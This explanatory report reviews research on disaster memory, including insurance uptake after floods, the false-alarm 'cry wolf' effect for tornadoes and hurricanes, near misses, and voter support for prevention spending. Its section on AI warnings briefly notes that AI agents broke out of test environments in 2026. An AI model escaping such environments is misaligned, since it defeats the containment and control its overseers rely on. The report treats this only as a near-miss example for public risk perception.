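People do not always discount the past. Gallagher (2014), in *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk*, cites research by Lucas Davis on communities with unusually many cancer cases, where house prices changed as the full-memory model predicts. Gallagher suggests this may be because all the cases came within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades.

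### Why later estimates differ

Later researchers have mostly found a shorter effect. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* (Kousky, 2016) covers the Atlantic and Gulf coast states from 2001 to 2010. The number of flood insurance policies rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and the increase was gone by the third year. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) covers only places where flood insurance is voluntary. Adoption rose by 7% in the year after a flood disaster declaration, and no effect remained after five years. The effect faded sooner in inland states.

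Kousky's main explanation for the increase is the rule that aid recipients in high-risk areas must buy insurance. When Kousky excluded the policies this rule required, hurricanes raised purchases by only 1.5%. Much of the increase was therefore compliance rather than a change of mind, and Gallagher's 9% rise for flooded communities probably overstates how much beliefs changed. The 3% rise among television viewers whose counties had no disaster is better evidence about beliefs, because they had no grants to accept and so the rule can't explain it.

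Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, found both kinds of buyer in New York after Hurricane Sandy. Before the storm there were about 78 policies for every 100 houses in the official flood zone, and about 26 per 100 in the area just outside it. Sandy flooded about 30% of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone's edge. Insurance take-up rose sharply in both areas. The increase vanished inside the zone after three years, which is how long the aid rule lasts, but persisted just outside it to the end of the data in 2021. The journal version, Ortega's *Learning from experience*, reports the same contrast.

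Petkov and Ortega think that owners outside the zone learned something new, because many had assumed they were safe and some may never have been flooded before. Owners inside the zone had lived for years with a map that showed they were at risk. But price could also explain the difference. Cheap policies were available outside the zone at the time, and owners inside it may have become just as worried but found the cover too expensive to keep.

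| Study | Places | Increase at its peak | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Flooded US communities, 1990–2007 | 9% | About nine years |
| Kousky | Atlantic and Gulf states after hurricanes, 2001–2010 | 7.2%, of which 1.5% voluntary | Under three years |
| Choi and colleagues | US areas where insurance is voluntary | 7% | Under five years |
| Petkov and Ortega | New York's flood zone after Sandy | Large | Three years |
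| Petkov and Ortega | Just outside that zone | Large | At least until 2021 |

The aid rule does not explain every difference between the studies. Choi and colleagues found a 7% rise where insurance is voluntary, far above Kousky's 1.5%. This may be because Kousky counted any hurricane whose centre crossed a county, and some of those storms may have flooded few homes. Similarly, Petkov and Ortega may have found a long-lasting response in New York because they used building-level flood records to identify neighbourhoods where water had entered houses. National studies average such neighbourhoods with places that only came close to flooding.

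A national average may also describe few places accurately. Contreras and colleagues searched county records for sudden shifts in insurance after floods and concluded that memory of floods may be considerably shorter, and more varied, than earlier research suggested. They sorted counties into five types, and some of those with the most vulnerable residents had a low perception of risk.

### When the reaction misfires

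People can also react strongly to a disaster and end up less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Driving the same distance is more dangerous, so the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for extra deaths on the roads. His *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) estimated 353 in three months, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) estimated 1,595 over a full year.

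More than 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so an increase of that size is hard to separate from ordinary variation. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the dispute that followed. Su and colleagues objected that driving was already growing by about 2.9% a year, which matches the increase Gigerenzer had attributed to fear of flying. They found a rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the attacks, which they attributed to stress making people drive worse.

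Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that monthly driving per person grew by an average of 27 miles after the 9/11 attacks, compared with 10 in the same months of earlier years. Driving grew most in states with more highway per resident. Across states, traffic deaths rose with the extra driving, not with closeness to New York. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, with a weaker effect later. On balance, the evidence suggests that some people switched from flying to driving and that this caused deaths, though the size of the shift is uncertain. Fear may not have been the only motive, since new security checks had made flying slower.

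The same fear had different consequences elsewhere. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads they could measure. London had 214 (15%) more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of that year, and no detectable rise in car casualties. Whether avoidance does harm depends on what people do instead, and they tend to choose whatever substitute is readily available.

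A disaster can also reassure people when it shouldn't. The risk of a flood is the same the year after one as it was the year before, but someone whose house has just flooded may think the bad luck is used up and another flood is now less likely. Psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy. The phrase "hundred-year flood" encourages it by suggesting that such floods come at regular hundred-year intervals.

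Insurance purchases rise after a flood, so most owners do not reason this way, though a minority hidden by the average may. Choi and colleagues found that a flood raised purchases substantially more if there had also been a flood the year before. Perhaps the second flood persuaded owners who had dismissed the first as a fluke.

### Protection that outlasts the memory

Owners are especially likely to let flood insurance lapse as their attention fades, because they have to pay for it again every year. Gallagher suggests selling policies that run for several years or renew automatically, so that a decision made just after a flood would last. Whether owners would gain depends partly on the price. Gallagher describes most premiums as 30–40% above expected payouts, while Wagner found that premiums in high-risk zones were well below expected payouts. In *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*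 (Resources), Kousky suggests that governments could require insurance with less opposition after a disaster than before one, but expects that making households keep it would be harder.

Changes to a building last without a yearly decision to keep them. Endendijk, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues (2025) surveyed homeowners in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands whose homes had flooded in July 2021. Those who received insurance compensation were more likely to take protective measures soon afterwards. The payment may have helped because it arrived while the owners still cared about floods and were already repairing their houses. Endendijk and colleagues also found that financial, institutional and psychological constraints limited what households did.

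The Netherlands had responded to an earlier disaster with far more permanent protection. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the country and killed more than 1,800 people. The flood was a focusing event, a sudden disaster that draws public and official attention to a problem. Within weeks the government appointed a commission of experts, and in 1958 the Delta Act committed the state to closing most of the region's sea inlets and strengthening its dikes. The last large barrier of the original programme, on the shipping route to Rotterdam, opened in 1997. That was 44 years after the flood, several times as long as a flood's effect on American insurance lasts, and many Dutch voters had been born since.

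Dikes settle and the sea rises, so construction alone would not have been enough. The commission also proposed numerical standards. In the most densely populated part of the coast, the defences had to withstand a water level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year. A 1996 law made safety standards binding and required regular inspections. If a dike fails an inspection, the authorities have to deal with it, even when the public is not thinking about floods.

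Dutch politics still affected the programme. In the 1970s environmentalists and fishermen objected to a dam that would have turned the Eastern Scheldt estuary into a lake. The government instead built a barrier with gates that close only in storms, which kept the flood protection but cost much more.

The Dutch response was unusual in ways that limit the comparison. Engineers had warned before 1953 that the dikes were too weak and had already worked on plans for closing the inlets, so the government had plans to adopt while the public was still shocked. Much of the country also lies below sea level, which makes flooding a national concern. In recent decades, American floods have seldom led to building on that scale, because the country had finished most of its large flood-control projects before 1980. Few communities joined a federal programme that rewards better management of flood plains,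 and Gallagher found no evidence that a recent flood made participating communities do more.

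## Do false alarms and near misses make people ignore warnings?

Someone who has lived for years on a hurricane coast has probably heard several warnings of storms that never hit. If people learn from such false alarms to ignore the next warning, rare hazards are especially hard to warn about, because most warnings of a rare event will be false even when the forecasters are competent.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

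Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on any given day. A detector catches 90% of the events and wrongly goes off on 5% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days there will be about 100 events, and the detector will catch about 90 of them. It will also go off on 5% of the other 9,900 days, giving 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, will be correct.

The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event, is 85% here. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, the share of quiet days on which the detector goes off, which is only 5%. The ratio is much higher because quiet days outnumber events by 99 to 1. If the event were ten times rarer, fewer than one warning in fifty would be correct.

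Forecasters can lower the ratio by waiting for stronger evidence before they warn, but then they miss more events. The table compares the detector above with two invented alternatives.

| Setting | Events caught (of 100) | Events missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: goes off on 20% of quiet days | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 95% |
| Original: goes off on 5% of quiet days | 90 | 10 | 495 | 85% |
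| Strict: goes off on 1% of quiet days | 60 | 40 | 99 | 62% |

The best setting depends on how burdensome a precaution is and how much harm it prevents. An alarm from the original detector raises the probability of the event from 1% to 15%, so a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than about 15% of the harm it would avert. Ten minutes in a basement easily passes that test for a tornado. The alarm needs to be more reliable to justify an expensive response, such as a mass evacuation or a vaccination campaign like the 1976 American campaign against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

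The US National Weather Service faces this trade-off with tornadoes. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms, and it warns of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one touches down just outside. Since 2012 the service has tried harder to avoid false alarms. Its false alarm ratio has fallen, but it also warns of a smaller share of tornadoes and gives less notice.

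### Laboratory evidence for warning fatigue

Warning fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were frequent, prolonged or did not come true. Researchers usually call it the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms are the cause. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, which describes Breznitz's 1984 book on the experiments.

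People can lose some trust in a warning and still act on it, so LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied decisions by asking 354 psychology students to run an imaginary road-maintenance company. Before each night, the students could spread salt for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, so even good advice to salt would often be a false alarm.

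A computer recommended salt 45 times to one group of students, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms, which the researchers treated as the normal level. It recommended salt 56 times to another group, and 38 (68%) were false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less money, though the effect was moderate.

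LeClerc and Joslyn also found that a slightly lower false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. A very low rate made decisions worse, probably because the computer did not recommend salt on many nights when salting would have been worthwhile. Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. This is probably because someone who hears of a 30% chance of frost expects most such nights to stay above freezing, so a mild night does not discredit the forecast.

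False alarms and missed events had opposite effects on spending in an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, which Nautilus also describes. People decided over ten imaginary seasons how much to spend on protection. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season. A forecaster who warns less often to protect public trust may therefore lose it by missing more extreme events.

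### Tornadoes

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where the local false alarm ratio was higher, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly an area's typical distance from the average, went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The pattern held when they measured the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over different periods.

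Simmons and Sutter estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%. But they thought the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, because false alarms and short notice had effects of about the same size.

Two years later, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on a single day. In Birmingham, where almost 80% of warnings were false, the television meteorologist James Spann had "no doubt" that a high false alarm ratio had killed people that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But one season cannot show how many people would have died if they had heard fewer false alarms. Casualty figures are indirect evidence because they do not record whether the victims heard the warning and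 ignored it.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews about what people did in response to 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Researchers called households in the affected county within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The published estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

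The same interviews make the result hard to explain. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. After the researchers allowed for other factors, people in counties with more false alarms did not report noticing more of them, and people who thought false alarms were common did not take less action. False alarms may have changed people's behaviour without their being aware of it, but another difference between the counties could also have produced the pattern. The study covered 17 events, so there were at most 17 county ratios to compare, regardless of how many people were interviewed. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution.

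Lim and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger sample. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 people across twelve southeastern states, including about 1,000 in mobile homes, which offer little protection from a tornado. Respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the average for their counties was about 87%. The guesses did not correlate with the county figures. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past tornado alert.

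People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This doesn't necessarily mean that false alarms encourage precaution, because people who took shelter may remember a false alarm better than people who ignored it. An earlier survey by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found the opposite, that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

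When Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms affected them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. People could give both answers, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. After a false alarm, they mainly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning. These answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, since people may not know how they will react and may prefer to sound responsible.

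### Hurricanes

Evacuating disrupts a family's life far more than spending a few minutes in a basement, so an unnecessary evacuation should severely test trust in warnings. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a cry-wolf effect and found none. The unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran, according to *Close encounters*, an article by the risk researcher Robin Dillon.

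Residents who evacuate unnecessarily once have experienced far fewer false alarms than people who have lived through years of tornado warnings. The reason for a hurricane false alarm is also unusually clear, because residents can follow the storm on television for days and see it turn away. Dow and Cutter's result therefore shows that people can forgive one expensive mistake, but not how they would feel after five.

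### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure false alarms. A county's official false alarm ratio may have little to do with what a household experiences. A tornado that crosses a field ten miles away makes the warning correct, but a family that saw only rain may count the warning as false. Another family may go through a violent storm without a tornado and think the warning was justified. Residents of the counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues also had little information from which to learn the official ratio. Their counties had averaged only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and the weather service does not tell the public afterwards which warnings were false.

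People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that was never justified. Some in the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. A warning followed by no event could therefore damage some people's trust but not others'.

In the laboratory, by contrast, every student knows at once whether the warning was right, and the next decision is almost identical to the last. These conditions make it easier to detect an effect of false alarms, but they probably exaggerate how much false alarms matter outside the laboratory, where a person deciding whether to shelter can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour. In the southeastern survey, people who had not acted on a warning most often said they had not believed the storm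 was a threat, and only 11% of respondents cited disbelief in the alert.

About 30% of the southeastern respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in the previous five years, and most of the rest lived in counties with high false alarm ratios. If trust falls mainly as false alarms go from occasional to common, a survey conducted almost entirely where they are already common would miss the decline. Simmons and Sutter compared areas across the whole country, so they were more likely to detect an effect, but they also had more differences between areas to account for.

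On balance, false alarms probably weaken people's response to warnings somewhat, and people can die as a result when a precaution has to be quick. The evidence does not support the claim that people stop listening after a few false alarms. Officials also have a reason to consider missed events, not just the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. In research by Ripberger and colleagues, missed tornadoes lowered trust in the weather service, as false alarms did, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

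### Warnings that never end

People can also tire of accurate warnings. On a hot, windy day, an Australian fire service may warn that any bushfire will spread fast, and the warning is correct even if no fire starts. After a summer of such days, residents may still pay less attention. Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, which draws on Mackie's own research into warning fatigue and Australian bushfires, argues that a quiet day doesn't prove a properly constructed warning wrong, just as a house that doesn't burn down doesn't prove that fire insurance was a mistake.

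The two problems need different remedies. After a false alarm, officials can explain what went wrong, and Mackie reports that people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning. The damage from repeated false alarms is harder to repair. When warnings go on too long or come too often, an explanation does little to help, because there was no error for people to forgive. Officials would have to warn less often or keep their strongest language for the worst days.

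The tornado surveys provide little evidence about this kind of fatigue, since two or three warnings a year are unlikely to exhaust anyone. Mobile-phone alerts may be more informative. American authorities sent more than 84,000 in the system's first ten years, for dangers ranging from storms to missing children. The disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton told Nautilus that someone who gets too many missing-person alerts might turn alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. In that case, one agency's alerts would have led someone to miss another agency's warning.

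False alarms may do more damage when people have never experienced a real one. The town of Carnation in Washington State lies downstream of a large dam and has a siren to warn its roughly 2,000 residents to flee if the dam fails. In July 2020 a maintenance crew accidentally set off the siren and a recorded message that the dam had failed. Families fled in heavy traffic, and some believed they were about to die. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

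Nautilus interviewed a resident who would now wait to find out whether the siren was real, even though they knew this was probably the wrong decision. But the director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left the centre better prepared. Reactions were also mixed in 2018, after officials in Hawaii mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the error. Some people lost trust in the agency, and others said they would be readier next time. Lim doubts that people used to tornadoes are a good guide to how others would respond to a warning of an unprecedented dam failure. Tornado forecasters issue many correct warnings every year, while all of the alarms from Carnation's siren have been false.

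### Near misses

Hurricane Bertha was both a false alarm and a near miss for South Carolina, because it could have struck the state but by chance did not. Safety experts see near misses as chances to learn without suffering the harm, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations often fail to learn from them because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate. A near miss can lower the felt risk without changing the calculated risk.

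Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters to see whether near misses make people less cautious. Participants who had experienced a near miss with flood damage chose less flood insurance than the others, and some chose none. Those who had earlier escaped by luck were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. The experts made the same mistake as the public, according to Newswise.

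Relaxing after a near miss is a mistake only if people already know the odds. If a storm on a certain path has a one-in-three chance of hitting a town, the next such storm has the same chance even if the last one missed. The participants had information that the risk was high, so a near miss gave them no good reason to relax.

When nobody knows the odds, a safe outcome is some evidence of safety. Suppose a resident thinks that storms on a given path are equally likely to have a 50% or a 10% chance of hitting, which averages to 30%. After one miss, the resident should lower the estimate to about 24%, which is a reason to worry slightly less but not to stay at home next time. If the resident had not known that storms could take that path, the near miss should raise the estimate, because it revealed a new way for disaster to happen.

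### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

The same near miss can reassure people or alarm them. Suppose a hurricane drops a large tree a metre from a house. The owner may conclude that the house came through the storm undamaged, or that a slightly different gust would have put the tree through the bedroom. Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" if they take it as a sign that they were nearly hurt. Neighbours can therefore experience the same storm as different kinds of near miss.

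Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were not reassured and took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

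Dillon reports that people with vulnerable (alarming) near-miss information are more likely to take precautions than people with resilient (reassuring) near-miss information. That comparison doesn't show whether they also take more precautions than people who have had no near miss. The alarming information may only undo the harm done by the reassuring information, so a campaigner who skilfully publicises a lucky escape might leave the public about as cautious as it was before.

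Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how dangerous an event feels, and have much less effect on how likely people think it is. If so, repeating the odds may not help someone reassured by a lucky escape, and describing the damage that nearly happened may work better. This is compatible with the road-salting experiment, where probabilities did help. Those students needed to understand why good advice was so often wrong, whereas a homeowner after a near miss may know the odds and still feel safe.

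Most of this evidence comes from people reading about imaginary situations. A study of a real near miss found weaker effects. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters thought Dorian might strike the state. The hurricane stayed offshore, and a few months later the researchers resurveyed 255 of the households. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but people's concern about the consequences of a flood, their estimate of its probability and the damage they expected had not changed significantly.

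Even the small fall in worry may have little to do with the near miss, since people worry more when a hurricane is heading towards them than on an ordinary day months later. To isolate the effect of the near miss, researchers would need to compare these residents with similar people whom Dorian had never threatened. They would also need to see what both groups did before the next storm, because people who are slightly less worried may still evacuate.

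### Repeated warnings about AI

A tornado warning covers a specified place and period, so anyone can check it afterwards. Many warnings of an AI catastrophe have no deadline, or one so distant that few of today's voters will see it, so nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio for them. Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century comes to about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. If an observer gives equal credence to Ord's estimate and to a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% for the whole century, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their credence in Ord's estimate only from 50% to 49.7%.

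But the public may see ten years of grave warnings without a catastrophe as ten false alarms, just as dry years make a flood plain feel safe. The studies of tornadoes and hurricanes don't show how strong this reaction would be, because none of them followed people through years of warnings about something that had never happened. Carnation is a closer case, but its siren gave a specific warning that residents could disprove within the hour.

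Forecasts with short deadlines are different, because a quiet period counts against them. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years and another gives 1%, an observer who initially trusted them equally should have only 34% confidence in the first after three safe years. Someone who names an early date to get attention therefore risks credibility that may be needed later. A forecaster who believes the date has good reason to give it, and the road-salting experiment suggests that stating a probability can limit the loss of credibility.

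Warnings without a date aren't subject to that test, but they give people no way to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Weather forecasters can point to the storms they predicted, and Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. People who warn about AI can build a similar record only from smaller, dated predictions, such as when AI systems will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Getting those right would be some evidence of good judgement, but it would not show that the forecaster is right about catastrophe.

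False alarms about AI are harder to forgive because people have to give up more to respond to them. A family that shelters from a tornado loses a few minutes and is usually relieved when nothing happens. Limits on AI could last for years and deprive people of products they want. If no catastrophe followed, nobody could easily tell whether the limits had worked or had never been necessary, whereas people who evacuate for a hurricane that turns away can at least see what they escaped.

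People can interpret near misses with AI in both of the ways that Tinsley and colleagues describe. After AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 without causing mass harm, a person could reasonably ask whether safeguards had limited the damage or the agents had not done anything worse. An investigation that answers this question gives the public better evidence than a reassuring or alarming description.

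## Do voters support spending on prevention?

Households can buy insurance or heed a warning, but only a government can build a levee for a whole valley or regulate an industry. Elected politicians have more reason to do these things if voters reward them. A much-cited study of American elections found that voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on prevention, while later surveys found that most Americans prefer prevention. These findings may both be right, because people can like a policy without voting for the politicians who provide it.

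### Disaster money and presidential votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra looked at whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more on disasters in the three years before the election. They used data from more than 3,000 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training.

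Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections and removed the national swing in each year. In simplified form, their equation for the governing party's share of the vote was:

vote share = county + year + β₁ · damage + β₂ · relief + β₃ · preparedness + β₄ · previous vote share

The "county" term covers whatever stays the same about a place, and the "year" term covers whatever affected the whole country that year. The equation includes disaster damage because voters may blame the president for the storm itself. It uses the natural logarithm of one plus dollars spent per person, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts for much more than a rise from $101 to $110. The table shows what the estimates imply for a rise from $1 to $10 per person.

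| Type of spending | Change in the governing party's vote share (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Relief for public work, such as clearing debris | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| Preparedness | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.1 |

Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained an average of one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent on disaster relief. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure".

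That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results, because relief won votes only when it went to individuals. Voters did not detectably reward spending on clearing debris, which is also a form of relief. More than 99% of preparedness money paid for shared projects, so voters may mainly be favouring payments to individuals over public works, rather than relief over prevention.

### How $1 came to save $15

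Healy and Malhotra also estimated whether preparedness reduced damage, again by comparing each county with itself over time. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. They turned this into dollars as follows:

- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so 0.105% of it was $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million.
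- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives about $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.
- Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which together cut the value of the benefit by about a third every four years. The dollar therefore saves about $5.00 in the first four years, $3.40 in the next four, $2.30 in the four after that, and so on, for a total of about $15.

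The statistical margin of error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and if it chose the most urgent ones, an extra dollar would save less. But preparedness pays for itself even at $3. Other estimates are similar. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of $13, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives $4–$15.

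### What politicians stand to gain

A president who cared only about re-election would put disaster money into relief, and federal spending followed that pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5.00 per person for the 1988 election to $68.18 for the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

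Relief also went disproportionately to the president's supporters. After accounting for disaster damage, Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the previous vote that the president's party had won. They found no such pattern for preparedness spending, as one would expect if politicians thought it would win them no votes. They estimated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, or $291 million in total, would have left the public about $4 billion better off.

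However, voters did not clearly punish spending on preparedness. A president who funds it mainly gives up the votes that the same money might have won as relief. Relief does not always win votes either. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the botched rescue better than the money that followed.

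### What people choose when asked

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly, in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024; printed in the Journal of Politics in April 2026). In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first, though only about half of each group wanted to spend more on it.

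People can give an answer like this without having thought about the subject before. Gilens and colleagues therefore tested whether the preference was firm:

- They gave people nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it, and 0.72 among people who had read both cases. Support for putting relief first was 0.61 and 0.55.
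- They described a governor seeking re-election who had "increased taxes and cut other government programs" to spend more on disasters. Compared with holding spending down, spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.
- Before mentioning either idea, they asked people what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief.
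- They repeated the main questions in 2023, when Covid was less prominent. Support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, twice as much as support for relief, but people still strongly preferred to put prevention first.

The test with counter-arguments is weaker evidence of support for prevention than it seems. After reading both cases, people on average leaned towards putting prevention before relief and also towards putting relief before prevention. These views contradict each other, so some people were probably agreeing with whatever they had just read. Prevention still had more support, though, so the preference is real even if many people hold it weakly.

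The question about governors is more like an election, and the result held when Gilens and colleagues counted only the first governor each person rated. But they told everyone what the governor had spent, which few real voters know, and people had no opponent or recession to distract them. The results show how voters might behave if they knew about prevention spending and were thinking about it.

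Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, and found 12 state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Of the 11 that legislatures put to voters at general elections, 82% passed, compared with 75% of all measures referred this way in a similar period. Voters approved $800 million for flood protection in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey. The sample is so small that one more defeat would have lowered the pass rate to 73%, and some of the votes followed a disaster. Still, the results show that majorities will vote directly for specific and expensive prevention.

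People voted on a single policy in each of these referendums, so the results can't show that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention. Georgia Tech's account of the research wrongly describes the referendums as proof that they do. The only evidence about candidates comes from the imaginary governors.

Another experiment found no preference for relief over prevention. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans read about a fictional town at risk of flooding and rated a policy to help it. They supported prevention as much as relief when the residents cooperated with the government, and more than relief when the residents did not. People seem to consider whether residents deserve help when judging relief, but not when judging prevention. Prejudice may still limit support for disaster spending. *Racial Attitudes and Views of Disaster* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that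 racial attitudes were among the strongest predictors of people's preferences about such spending.

### Do legislators misread their voters?

If prevention is this popular, legislators may be missing an opportunity. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents who learned what their state spent and what past disasters had cost wanted about six times as much spending on both.

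The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but they said they responded less to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. In a brief based on the research, the 2035 Initiative explains that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief and expect relief to help them win re-election.

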